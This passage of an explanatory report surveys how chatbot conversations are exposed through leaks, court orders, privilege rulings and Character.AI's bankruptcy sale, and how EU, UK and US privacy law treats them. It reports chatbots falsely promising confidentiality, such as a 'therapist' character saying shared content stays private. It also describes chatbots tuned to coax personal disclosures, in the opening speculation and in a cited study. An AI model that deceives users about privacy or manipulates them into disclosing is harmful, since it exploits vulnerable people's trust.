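Such a motive would be hard to detect from outside, because a chatbot tuned to please people could sound the same as one tuned to make them talk about themselves. The clearest evidence would be an internal test of how different tones affected how much users disclosed or how much ad revenue they generated. Companies that already compare versions of a chatbot by how often people return could run this test with little extra effort.

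## Leaks, court orders and the sale of chat archives

A company chooses whether to use conversations for training or advertising, and describes those uses in its policies. Stored conversations can also leave the company through a security failure, a court order or a bankruptcy sale, and no privacy setting fully prevents this.

### Conversations that leaked

Forbes reported the first case in the table, the research site Cybernews the second, the security firm Koi the third and the news site 404 Media the fourth.

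| Case | Cause | Scale | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Grok chats, August 2025 | The share button made a public page that search engines could list, without warning users | More than 370,000 conversations | Medical and psychological questions, uploaded files, a password |
| Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, two companion apps, October 2025 | A server with no access control | 43 million messages and 600,000 images and videos, from over 400,000 users | Mostly sexual conversations |
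| Urban VPN Proxy and related browser extensions, December 2025 | Code in the extensions copied chats from the user's browser | About 8 million installations; number of chats unknown | Whole conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and others |
| Chat & Ask AI, January 2026 | A wrongly configured database | 300 million messages from over 25 million users | Many subjects, including suicide and drugs |

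None of these leaks required a stolen password. Grok's users had pressed a share button, probably to show a chat to one or two people. OpenAI had asked for permission more clearly, by making users tick a box before a shared chat became "discoverable". Fast Company still found nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations in Google's results in July 2025, some of them about mental health. OpenAI withdrew the option within days, but 404 Media reported that a researcher had already copied nearly 100,000 shared chats.

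Meta's AI app, launched in April 2025, had a public feed called Discover. Chats stayed private unless the user pressed "share" and then "post", yet by June reporters were finding medical questions and legal troubles in the feed, some under recognisable usernames. Nobody has published a count of these posts. Some users may have wanted an audience, but others evidently thought their chats were still private.

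Chat & Ask AI passed its users' messages to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The much less well-known company behind the app stored its own copy of them, which the large companies' security could not protect. The Chattee and GiMe records contained no names, but they included IP addresses and device identifiers, which someone could match with data from other leaks. In both cases, the only people known to have opened the data were researchers who reported the fault, but others may have found it first.

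The browser extensions are the hardest for users to guard against. Urban VPN Proxy offered privacy, but a July 2025 update added code that copied every prompt and reply, even when the VPN was off. Koi found that the publisher shared the data with an affiliated data broker. Deleting a chat from ChatGPT would not delete a copy the extension had already taken.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. The newspaper also argued that ChatGPT could reproduce the articles, and that users who had asked it to do so might delete the evidence. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve the output logs it would otherwise have deleted.

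The order covered deleted and temporary chats on Free, Plus and Pro accounts, but not ChatGPT Enterprise. It stopped applying to new chats on 26 September 2025. For more than four months, users who deleted a conversation could wrongly believe it was gone after the usual 30 days. OpenAI said it stored these chats separately and let only a small legal and security team see them.

A second dispute concerned which chats the newspaper's lawyers could read. They had asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. It later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats, which it estimated at less than 0.01% of the sample, or fewer than 2,000 conversations. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. The newspaper's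 side could argue that the other chats matter too, because measuring how often ChatGPT reproduces articles requires counting the times it doesn't.

The court relied on the removal of identifiers and on an order limiting who may see the sample. Stein also distinguished these users from people whose phones the government had tapped, because the users had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily. If personal data were as common in the sample as in the histories Karnam and colleagues collected (35% of conversations), about 7 million of the chats would originally have contained some. The people who wrote them were not parties to the case, and a chat can still reveal whom it is about after names are removed.

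### Police and opponents in court

Police can ask a chatbot company for one person's records. In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known federal warrant for OpenAI to identify a user from prompts. A suspect had told an undercover agent investigating a child abuse website about two harmless things he had asked ChatGPT. The agents knew the prompts and wanted the name of the person who had typed them. Even trivial messages can therefore matter to an investigation as much as confessions.

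Police and lawyers can often get a user's chats without asking the company. Police who search a phone can read the chats on it, as they did in a 2025 vandalism case in Missouri, where a student had asked ChatGPT how much trouble he was in. In a civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. If the woman with bipolar disorder and her wife disagreed about money in a divorce, the wife's lawyer could ask for the woman's conversations about the rent, and she would have to hand over the relevant ones. The court could also penalize her for deleting them once she expected the lawsuit.

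### Whether a conversation with a chatbot is privileged

Privilege lets a person keep certain communications out of court. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice. A separate "work product" protection covers material prepared for a lawsuit.

*United States v. Heppner* (2026) tested both. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, learned that he was the target of a fraud investigation and used Claude to work out possible defences. FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. He had entered information from his lawyers and later sent them the results, but they had not told him to use Claude.

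Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection applied. Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' conversations and disclose them to others, including government authorities. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. They were not work product because he had prepared them on his own initiative. Rakoff suggested that the answer might have been different if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude.

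In the same month a magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employment case. The plaintiff was representing herself with help from ChatGPT, and the court refused to make her hand over the ChatGPT material. The federal rule for civil cases protects work product prepared by "a party", even without a lawyer. A party loses this protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent, or in a way that makes an opponent likely to get it. The judge regarded ChatGPT as a tool rather than a person to whom the plaintiff had disclosed anything.

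The two rulings can be partly reconciled, since one concerned a criminal defendant with lawyers and the other a civil plaintiff without any. But they differ on whether typing something into a chatbot amounts to telling a third party, and neither binds other courts.

Neither ruling would help someone who uses a chatbot as a therapist. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court recognised a privilege for confidential conversations with licensed psychotherapists, including social workers. If the woman had told a psychiatrist that she had stopped her medication, a federal court would normally keep that statement out of evidence. The privilege does not cover the same disclosure to a chatbot, because a chatbot has no licence.

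### The proposal for an "AI privilege"

Sam Altman suggested in June 2025, during the dispute over deleted chats, that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor, and called the idea "AI privilege". The best argument for it is the one the Supreme Court accepted for therapists. People will not speak frankly if a court can later hear what they said, and society benefits when they get help. Also, many chatbot users can't afford a lawyer or a therapist, so the present rules protect richer people's confidences better.

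One objection to a privilege for chatbot conversations is that existing privileges come with duties. A therapist can lose her licence for gossiping about a patient, while a chatbot company may use the same conversation to train models or choose ads. A privilege would limit courts' access to the conversation without restricting the company's use of it. It would also cover a very wide range of material, because people use chatbots for everything from talking about grief to making spreadsheets, and a court would have to decide which conversations resembled therapy.

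The effect of a privilege also depends on who holds it, because chat logs are evidence against the companies as well as against users. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, based their 2025 lawsuit against OpenAI on his conversations with ChatGPT. A family in their position could probably waive a privilege that belonged to the user, but if the company could invoke it too, it might hide evidence of its own product's faults. A narrow privilege that belongs to the user and covers only conversations seeking medical, psychological or legal help would meet this objection, though not the objection about duties.

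### How bankruptcy law treats a privacy promise

When an American company goes bankrupt, it can sell its customer records to pay its debts. In 2000 an online toy shop, Toysmart, tried to sell its customer list after promising never to share it. The Federal Trade Commission sued, and Congress changed the Bankruptcy Code in 2005.

The rule applies if the company had told individuals that it would not transfer their personally identifiable information to outsiders, and if that policy was in force on the day it filed for bankruptcy. It may then sell the information in only two circumstances:

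- the sale is consistent with the policy; or
- a consumer privacy ombudsman has been appointed, and the court approves the sale after a hearing, having considered the circumstances and found no showing that the sale would break other laws.

The ombudsman is an independent expert chosen by the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies. She can tell the court what the privacy policy allows, what customers could lose or gain, and which alternatives would do less harm, but she cannot block a sale.

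The law, which Congress wrote with mailing lists in mind, fits chatbots poorly. Its definition of personally identifiable information covers names, addresses, phone numbers and card numbers, and extends to other facts only if disclosing them would lead to the person being contacted or identified. A diagnosis in a chat log is far more sensitive than an email address, but it may fall outside the definition unless it helps identify someone. Because the rule relies on the policy in force at the time of filing, a company can also weaken its promise shortly beforehand, although other laws may still hold it to the earlier one.

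### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk with invented characters, including "therapists". Its owner, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, as case 26-11603. Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month while defending itself against lawsuits and investigations over product safety. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* describes the user data as the main asset left for creditors.

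The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice in October setting conditions for any buyer. It quoted a Character.AI "therapist" that told consumer groups testing it, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*). The US Trustee gave a similar example of a chatbot that, when asked whether conversations were private, described itself as "a safe, confidential space" (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*).

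Zhan and colleagues had their empathetic chatbots make similar promises, and those chatbots aroused less suspicion than the ones that simply asked for information. Character.AI's characters make such promises because they suit the role, and the promises may have no legal force. The Bankruptcy Code refers to a policy that the company discloses, and a court might well decide that a fictional therapist's statement is not such a policy.

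The written policy was less reassuring. In it, the company told users, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*), but the policy also permitted a transfer of personal information if the company was sold. The Trustee called the policy "ambiguous" and pointed out that the company had updated it on 1 July, while it was already looking for a buyer. The Trustee therefore wanted the company to put on record the earlier versions and how it had told users about the changes.

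*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) relays a report that, at a hearing on 30 October, the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. Nguyen (2026) announced in *Keeping Kids Safe*, for Oregon's justice department, that by 18 November the judge had ordered the appointment and the Trustee had picked Lucy Thompson, a data privacy expert.

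Meanwhile, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was formed on 13 November, and the next day Character.AI named the LLC's $10 million offer as the opening bid. The signed contract called for a court order that would let chats and account data pass to the buyer without further consent from users and free the buyer from liability for earlier conversations. Character.AI's own assurances about privacy consents would expire when the sale closed (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

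On 23 November a coalition that had grown to 42 attorneys general objected to the sale. They said it covered the chats of more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. The records included IP addresses and the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. Users had told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. According to Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*, the buyer would have no duty to honour deletion requests and could resell the data.

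The company had said in October that its privacy policy still protected users. This is consistent with the states' complaint, because the policy could remain in force until the sale even if the contract didn't bind the buyer to it afterwards. Sydney Saubestre, a privacy analyst quoted by Smalley, thinks the old policy would bind the buyer anyway, at least until users agreed to a new one. An explicit condition in the sale order would settle whether the buyer is bound more reliably than either argument.

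Character.AI had also asked to keep the bidder's backer secret. The judge approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder only after the company named the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The Trustee and the ombudsman then withdrew their objections to the bidder's status, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The states continued to oppose the sale.

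### What the winning bid includes

Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December after raising its offer. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), denies that this is "a sale of user data to a data buyer" and says that user information moves with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts. The table combines the announcement with Faisal's account of the bids.

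| | Smirks and Pangs | Disney |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $24.7 million in cash, over $32 million with other consideration | $20 million |
| Receives | The brand, website, apps and AI models, with users' accounts, characters and chat histories | A non-exclusive licence to some technology, and certain legal claims |
| Does not receive | Accounts of under-18 users and their data | User data or finished models |

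Excluding minors' accounts is a real concession, but it may not remove all the chats that minors wrote. The 2.1 million figure counts accounts that declared an age under 18, and children often give a false age. Someone who joined at 16 and has since turned 18 may also count as an adult now. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the attorneys general had argued state law bars the sale of chats "created when they were minors". That category is broader than the accounts of people who are minors today. The announcement also does not promise to delete the excluded data.

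If about 19 million American accounts transfer, the buyer is paying roughly $1.30 in cash for each, including the app and the models. By comparison, when the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt, a research institute led by its co-founder Anne Wojcicki won the auction in June 2025 with a bid of $305 million, or about $20 for each of some 15 million customers. The institute agreed to new limits on the use of the data, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025). The case suggests that an archive can still sell with such limits.

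The judge had not approved either Character.AI sale when the auction ended. He was due to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete both sales around 31 December. If the winning deal falls through, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform.

### Time and the archive

Leaks, legal demands and bankruptcies are all unlikely in any given month, but a stored conversation stays exposed to them for as long as a copy exists. If the chance of such an event is p a year and stays constant, the chance of at least one in n years is

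1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the yearly chance of exposure were 2%, an invented figure, the risk would be about 0.17% for a conversation that the company deletes after 30 days and about 18% for one it keeps for ten years. The real chance is unlikely to stay constant, since a company short of money may spend less on security and have more reason to sell its archive.

Deletion lowers the risk only if it reaches every copy and happens in time. After filing for bankruptcy, Character.AI reminded users that they could delete their accounts. Under the contract the states objected to, a deletion request would have less force once the sale closed. The company may also need to keep some chats as evidence for the lawsuits against it.

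## European data protection law

Character.AI's American users depended largely on what the company had promised them. The European Union's GDPR instead requires a company to have a legal basis for each thing it does with personal data. It also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. If the woman with bipolar disorder lived in Spain and had typed her message into ChatGPT, an Irish subsidiary of OpenAI would be responsible for her data.

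### What kind of data she typed

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A user's account identifies her, so the whole of any message she sends is personal data, and so is anything the company running the AI infers from it, even wrongly. Deleting her name would not change this if someone could still reasonably work out who she is.

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids companies from processing special category data unless one of ten exceptions applies. The ban covers a user's diagnosis and medication but not their rent arrears.

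The words "my wife" in a chatbot conversation are probably special category data, because of a 2022 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice (C-184/20). A Lithuanian ethics commission had published officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. The court held that publishing the names meant processing special category data, because a person's sexual orientation can be deduced from their partner's name. In 2024 (C-21/23), the court similarly treated orders for medicines from an online pharmacy as health data, even though customers might be buying for someone else. A question to a chatbot about lithium doses would probably count as health data too.

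A 2023 ruling on Meta (C-252/21) goes further. Germany's competition authority had stopped the company from combining Facebook accounts with records of people's visits to other websites without their consent. The court said Article 9 applies whether or not the sensitive information is correct and whether or not the company wanted it. If a company collects data in a block and can't separate the items, one sensitive item brings the whole block under the prohibition. The rent arrears might therefore get the stricter protection because they are in the same message as the diagnosis. If she wrote about the rent in a separate chat, only the ordinary rules would apply.

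Read literally, these rulings make many conversations sensitive, since even a request for halal recipes hints at a religion. The court has not said how strong a hint must be for the data to count as sensitive.

### A legal basis for each use

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal bases for using personal data. Chatbot companies mostly rely on consent, a contract with the user, or legitimate interest. To use legitimate interest, a company must have a lawful aim, the processing must be necessary for that aim, and the person's interests and rights must not outweigh it.

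For special category data, the company also needs one of the Article 9 exceptions, which do not include contract or legitimate interest. The healthcare exception requires a professional bound by secrecy. A commercial chatbot therefore usually has to rely on explicit consent. The table gives the most plausible bases under current law, though regulators have not ruled on most of these uses.

| Use of the message | Rent arrears, in a separate chat | Diagnosis |
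|---|---|---|
| Answering it | Contract | Explicit consent, on a strict reading |
| Saving it in memory | Legitimate interest or consent | Explicit consent |
| Training a model on it | Legitimate interest, if it passes the test | Explicit consent, or removal before training |
| Choosing ads from the current chat | Legitimate interest, according to OpenAI | Explicit consent |
| Choosing ads from past chats and memory | Consent | Explicit consent |

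Even replying to her is legally awkward. The contract allows the company to process what she says about her rent, because a chatbot can't reply to a message without processing it. For the diagnosis, the closest guidance is an example from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators. In the example, an airline passenger asks for help boarding a plane. The airline needs to know about her health to arrange this, but it still asks for her explicit consent. By that reasoning, a chatbot company should ask for explicit consent before it processes messages about health. The company could argue that a user who types her diagnosis and presses "send" has already made her wishes clear enough.

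Even if the company is right about that, she has agreed only to its using her message to answer her. Consent must be specific to a purpose, informed, freely given, and as easy to withdraw as to give. For special category data, it must also be explicit. She asked for help and did not mention advertising or future models. Leaving a default setting switched on is not consent either, since the Court of Justice ruled in 2019 (C-673/17) that a pre-ticked box does not count.

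Another exception covers facts that a person has "manifestly made public". Under the Meta ruling, the person must have deliberately chosen to show them to an unlimited number of people. The Grok users whose shared chats appeared in search engines had probably not made that choice. In 2024 the court considered the case of Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner who had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event (C-446/21). It held that his remark did not allow Meta to use other data about his orientation to choose ads for him.

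Even when a company has a legal basis for processing data, the principle of purpose limitation bars it from reusing that data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Compatibility depends on how closely the purposes are linked, how sensitive the data is, and how the reuse could affect the person. Using a user's message to fix a fault in that day's service is close to the reason she sent it, while using it to choose a loan ad six months later is not.

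Data minimisation means using no more data than the purpose requires. A memory feature that helps with recipes may need to store a user's allergy, but not their bipolar disorder. In the Schrems case, the court also held that this principle forbids a platform from basing its advertising on everything it has collected, without limits on time or type of data.

A contract is a weak legal basis for memory that is on by default. The Meta ruling allows this basis only for processing that is objectively indispensable to the service, and ChatGPT operated for more than a year without memory, which suggests that memory is not indispensable. Claude's opt-in for health memories comes closer to explicit consent than ChatGPT's default does. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, so a user who restarted her medication could demand that the company correct an entry that lists her as not taking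 it.

### Training and Opinion 28/2024

Companies often rely on legitimate interest to train models, and the EDPB accepted in December 2024 that they sometimes can. Its Opinion 28/2024, requested by the Irish regulator, gives a chatbot that assists users as an example of a legitimate aim. The company must still check whether it could achieve the same result with less personal data, and consider what users reasonably expect. A notice in the privacy policy is not enough to show that users expect their data to be used for training. Grosse and Ebert found ignorance about training among British users, which weakens the companies' case. Companies can strengthen it by giving users an easy way to refuse before training begins.

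The opinion does not analyse the two hardest issues her message raises, which are special category data and whether training is compatible with the purpose for which a company first collected the data. Article 9 still applies in full to her diagnosis, and an opt-out setting does not provide explicit consent. A company that trains on chats by default would therefore have to remove health information first, and any filter will miss some of it.

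The EDPB regards a trained model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant, and it expects developers to document how they tested this. If a company trained a model unlawfully, regulators can order it to delete the data or, in the worst case, the model. Because nobody can remove a single conversation from a trained model, such an order could cost a company far more than a fine.

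### Advertising

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *ChatGPT-Werbung* that OpenAI's European privacy policy has set out the legal basis for each kind of ad since August 2026. The policy relies on consent for personalised ads, and on legitimate interest for generic ads and for measuring how well ads work for advertisers.

Asking users for consent to personalised ads is in line with the Meta ruling, which held that people can't reasonably expect a free social network to use their data to personalise ads without their consent. The court added that people who refuse must have an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". In April 2024 the EDPB advised that large platforms should usually also offer a free alternative without behavioural advertising. ChatGPT's generic mode seems to meet this standard, since users can refuse personalised ads without paying or losing features.

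The basis for generic ads is less secure. Cornelißen points out that the policy gives OpenAI's own view of its legal position, which no regulator or court had assessed. The ad system has to process a conversation even to recognise that it concerns mental health and should carry no ads. A regulator would be unlikely to punish OpenAI for a filter that protects users, but OpenAI would still need an Article 9 exception to run an advertising system on the conversation.

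The GDPR also gives people an unconditional right to object to direct marketing. If generic ads in a chatbot count as direct marketing, a user could object to them too. OpenAI's limited ad-free mode would satisfy that objection, but the law is unclear on whether a company may impose such limits on users who object.

### The wife

The message reveals that another woman is married to someone with bipolar disorder, may face eviction, and is probably lesbian or bisexual. She has no contract with OpenAI and has not consented to anything. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so the user breaks no law by mentioning her, but the exemption doesn't cover OpenAI. The Meta ruling explicitly covers sensitive information about people other than the user.

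A company that gets someone's personal data from another person must normally tell the person the data is about, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. OpenAI would usually have no way to contact the wife, and the law doesn't require it to collect more data just to identify her. She could ask for a copy of her data, but she would first have to suspect that OpenAI had it. The company's reply would then have to respect the user's rights, which it could harm by revealing the missed medication, for instance.

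Applied strictly, Article 9 would make it almost impossible to discuss one's family with a chatbot. Courts may look for a way to avoid this result. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that a search engine's duties concerning sensitive data on other people's web pages arise when the person concerned asks it to remove a link (C-136/17). A German court used similar reasoning about Meta's AI training in 2025. This approach would let ordinary conversations continue, but it would do little for someone, such as a user's wife, who never learns that a message mentions her.

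### Italy's cases against Replika and OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has been the most active European regulator of chatbots. In February 2023 it ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In May 2025 it announced a €5 million fine for Replika's American developer, Luka. Insurance Journal's *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (2025) reports that the Garante found the company had no legal basis for processing users' data and no age verification.

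Luka had since added an age check, but IAPP's *Italy's DPA reaffirms ban on Replika over AI and children's privacy concerns* describes how users could get around it by entering a false age and then editing their profile. The privacy policy was available only in English and referred to an American children's privacy law that doesn't apply in Italy. The Garante gave Luka 30 days to fix the policy and the age check.

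These findings concern basic compliance more than companionship, and the Garante did not decide whether a chatbot may use warmth to encourage disclosure. It opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained the underlying model, which could matter more to users who had confided in Replika. A note in Garante Privacy's *AI* (2025) refers to a pending appeal against the fine. Neither the appeal nor the training investigation appears to have a published outcome.

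The OpenAI case began with a fault on 20 March 2023 that let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante ordered a temporary block in Italy. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), it accused OpenAI of:

- training its models without a legal basis;
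- failing to notify the Garante of the data breach;
- giving users and others inadequate privacy information;
- having no age verification;
- failing to run a publicity campaign that the Garante had previously ordered.

The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026 (Cross-Border Data Forum, *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, 2026). It considered only OpenAI's jurisdictional objection, the first of its ten grounds of appeal, and held that the Garante should have transferred the case to Ireland. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the regulator where a company has its main European establishment leads cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment in February 2024, nine months before the Garante reached its decision.

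The judgment therefore doesn't establish whether OpenAI broke the law. ADVANT Nctm, an Italian law firm, expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, are less confident and find the court's reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) explains their concern that Ireland may have no power over conduct before February 2024, which would leave nobody able to judge it. The gap is most serious for the data breach, which ended before the Irish subsidiary existed. Training on chats has continued, so Ireland could still investigate it.

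The Garante could have appealed to Italy's supreme court, but as of late November the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) listed nothing after the annulment. If the annulment stands, Replika's much smaller fine may be the main surviving GDPR penalty against a chatbot company. PPC Land estimates that nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced since 2018 has been annulled or faces a court challenge. Europe's rules on chatbots are strict, but regulators have had little success in enforcing them. As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have ruled on chatbot advertising or memory.

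### The AI Act on manipulation and disclosure

The EU's AI Act has banned harmful manipulation by AI systems since February 2025. The ban applies to deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

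A sympathetic reply alone would not meet these conditions. A chatbot that used the woman's despair about eviction to push her into a ruinous loan might meet them, because her illness could count as a disability and her debt as an economic vulnerability. The ban would be harder to apply to a chatbot that only coaxed personal facts out of her, like the empathetic ones in the experiment by Zhan and colleagues. A regulator would have to show that disclosing the facts was likely to cause significant harm, which depends on who received them afterwards.

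From August 2026, the EU AI Act is due to require companies to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. The rule targets deception, and it could even lead users to disclose more if, as the no-judgment account holds, people confide in machines because they don't expect to be judged. The Act also requires notice when a system recognises emotions from biometric data, which could include a user's voice, but it doesn't treat inferring a user's mood from typed text as emotion recognition.

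### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Its delays to AI Act deadlines took effect in July 2026, but its amendments to the GDPR are still proposals.

The Commission wanted a new Article 88c to confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April 2026 that the member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, had rejected the article in their draft. But the position they agreed on 21 October includes a version of it, numbered 88bis.

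Under the Council's text, as described in *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), companies with a legitimate interest could use ordinary personal data for AI without consent, but they would still have to weigh that interest against people's rights. People could object to the use of their data for AI, whatever its legal basis. Special category data could be present in training data only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if this were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

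This would give the company a stronger legal case for training on information about the rent arrears of the woman in the example. The new exception could cover her diagnosis if the company had collected it only by accident, but that would be hard to argue when people so often ask the service about their health.

According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data. But it added a rule that data with names replaced by codes is not personal data for an outside recipient who can't identify the people in it. An outside developer who couldn't identify the woman might therefore have no GDPR duties when it receives her chat. If the developer passed the chat to her landlord, who could recognise her, the GDPR would apply again. Contractors who process data on the company's behalf would always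 be covered by the GDPR.

Other changes would reduce what users and regulators learn. Companies would have to report a data breach to regulators only if it posed a high risk to people, and within 96 hours instead of 72. They could also more easily refuse users' excessive requests for their own data. Depending on the final wording, this might affect research like that of Karnam and colleagues, who relied on users' right to a copy of their conversations.

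None of this is law yet, and the current GDPR applies until the European Parliament and the Council agree. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported in October that the Parliament expected to agree its position in February 2027 and then negotiate with the Council. But on 7 December, Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reported that the Parliament's talks had paused because of a split in its largest group, the centre-right EPP.

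### The argument over legitimate interest

Companies mainly argue that the current rules are uncertain. Many already rely on legitimate interest as their legal basis for training, and they want the law to confirm that they can. In *Digital Regulation*, the law firm Osborne Clarke welcomes the proposed changes as clarification rather than a fundamental reversal. Companies also object that requiring consent would shrink their training data. Some courts have been receptive. In May 2025, a court in Cologne accepted legitimate interest as the basis for Meta's training on adults' public posts and refused, in a preliminary ruling, to stop it.

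Schrems's campaign group, noyb, calls the change "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026) and argues that companies' profits would typically override users' rights. The group says the rule would cover people who were never customers and chats written decades ago, and would mostly help the large American companies that already hold the most data. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor see no need for the provision, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* (2026). If lawmakers keep it, the two bodies want clearer rules on the balancing test and the right to object.

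The two sides disagree partly about what the Council's text means. noyb reads it as assuming that a company's interest wins, while Cornelißen reads it as preserving the balancing test. If a company must still weigh each use, it could fail the test for intimate chats even if it passes for public posts. noyb lists Germany among the supporters, but Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany's reported objections mainly concerned matters other than AI training.

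Industry's case against requiring consent for training is much stronger for text collected from the public web than for chatbot conversations. A company can ask its own users for consent on the screen where they type, which it can't easily do with millions of strangers. In 2025, Anthropic required existing users to choose whether their conversations could be used for training, which shows that asking is practical. A consent requirement would leave companies with less data, but that is a weaker objection than being unable to comply.

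### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU. Her message would still be personal data there, and the diagnosis, but not the rent, would be special category data. But British courts don't have to follow the rulings on Lithuania's declarations and on Meta, which came after the UK had left. Under the British regulator's guidance, whether an inference counts as special category data depends on how certain it is and whether the company draws it deliberately. The words "my wife" may therefore get less protection in Britain if the company doesn't use what they imply.

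The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a list of "recognised legitimate interests", such as preventing crime and safeguarding vulnerable people, for which a company doesn't have to carry out the balancing test. AI training is not on the list, although ministers can add to it. A chatbot company could use the safeguarding provision to alert someone about a user in danger, but it would need a separate ground for any health information it passed on.

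Britain's best-known chatbot case ended without a fine. In October 2023 the data protection regulator threatened to stop Snap from offering My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, because the company might not have properly assessed the privacy risks, particularly to children. Snap carried out a fuller assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024.

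## Law in the United States and Asia

The United States has no general privacy law comparable to the GDPR. Congress has passed separate laws for particular industries, so how well the law protects a fact depends mostly on who holds it.

### The same diagnosis in a clinic and in a chat

HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, is the main federal law on health privacy. It binds health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the contractors that handle patient data for them. If the woman with bipolar disorder tells her psychiatrist that she has stopped her medication, the psychiatrist can share this for treatment and billing, but needs her written authorisation to sell it or use it for most marketing.

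HIPAA usually doesn't apply to health information that someone types into a consumer chatbot. According to guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, the rules don't cover health information held by anyone other than HIPAA's covered entities and their business associates, such as a consumer app. Several health and legal experts told CyberScoop that companies offering health chatbots to consumers are almost certainly outside HIPAA.

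HIPAA can apply to one of a company's products and not another. When a hospital uses ChatGPT for Healthcare with patient data, OpenAI is normally one of the hospital's contractors and has to follow HIPAA. When a patient connects her own medical records to ChatGPT, HIPAA still protects the hospital's copy but doesn't cover the copy OpenAI receives.

Financial privacy law has a similar limit. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires banks, lenders and other financial businesses to explain their privacy practices, keep customers' data secure, and let customers opt out of some sharing with outside companies. A chatbot company doesn't become a financial business just because a user mentions her rent arrears. ChatGPT's finance feature is harder to classify, since the FTC's definition of a financial institution includes some businesses that give financial advice or process financial data.

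In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule directly addressing connected bank accounts. A company that received bank data at a customer's request could have used it only as reasonably necessary to provide the service the customer asked for, which would have ruled out targeted advertising. In October 2025 a federal court barred the bureau from enforcing the rule until the bureau finished reconsidering it.

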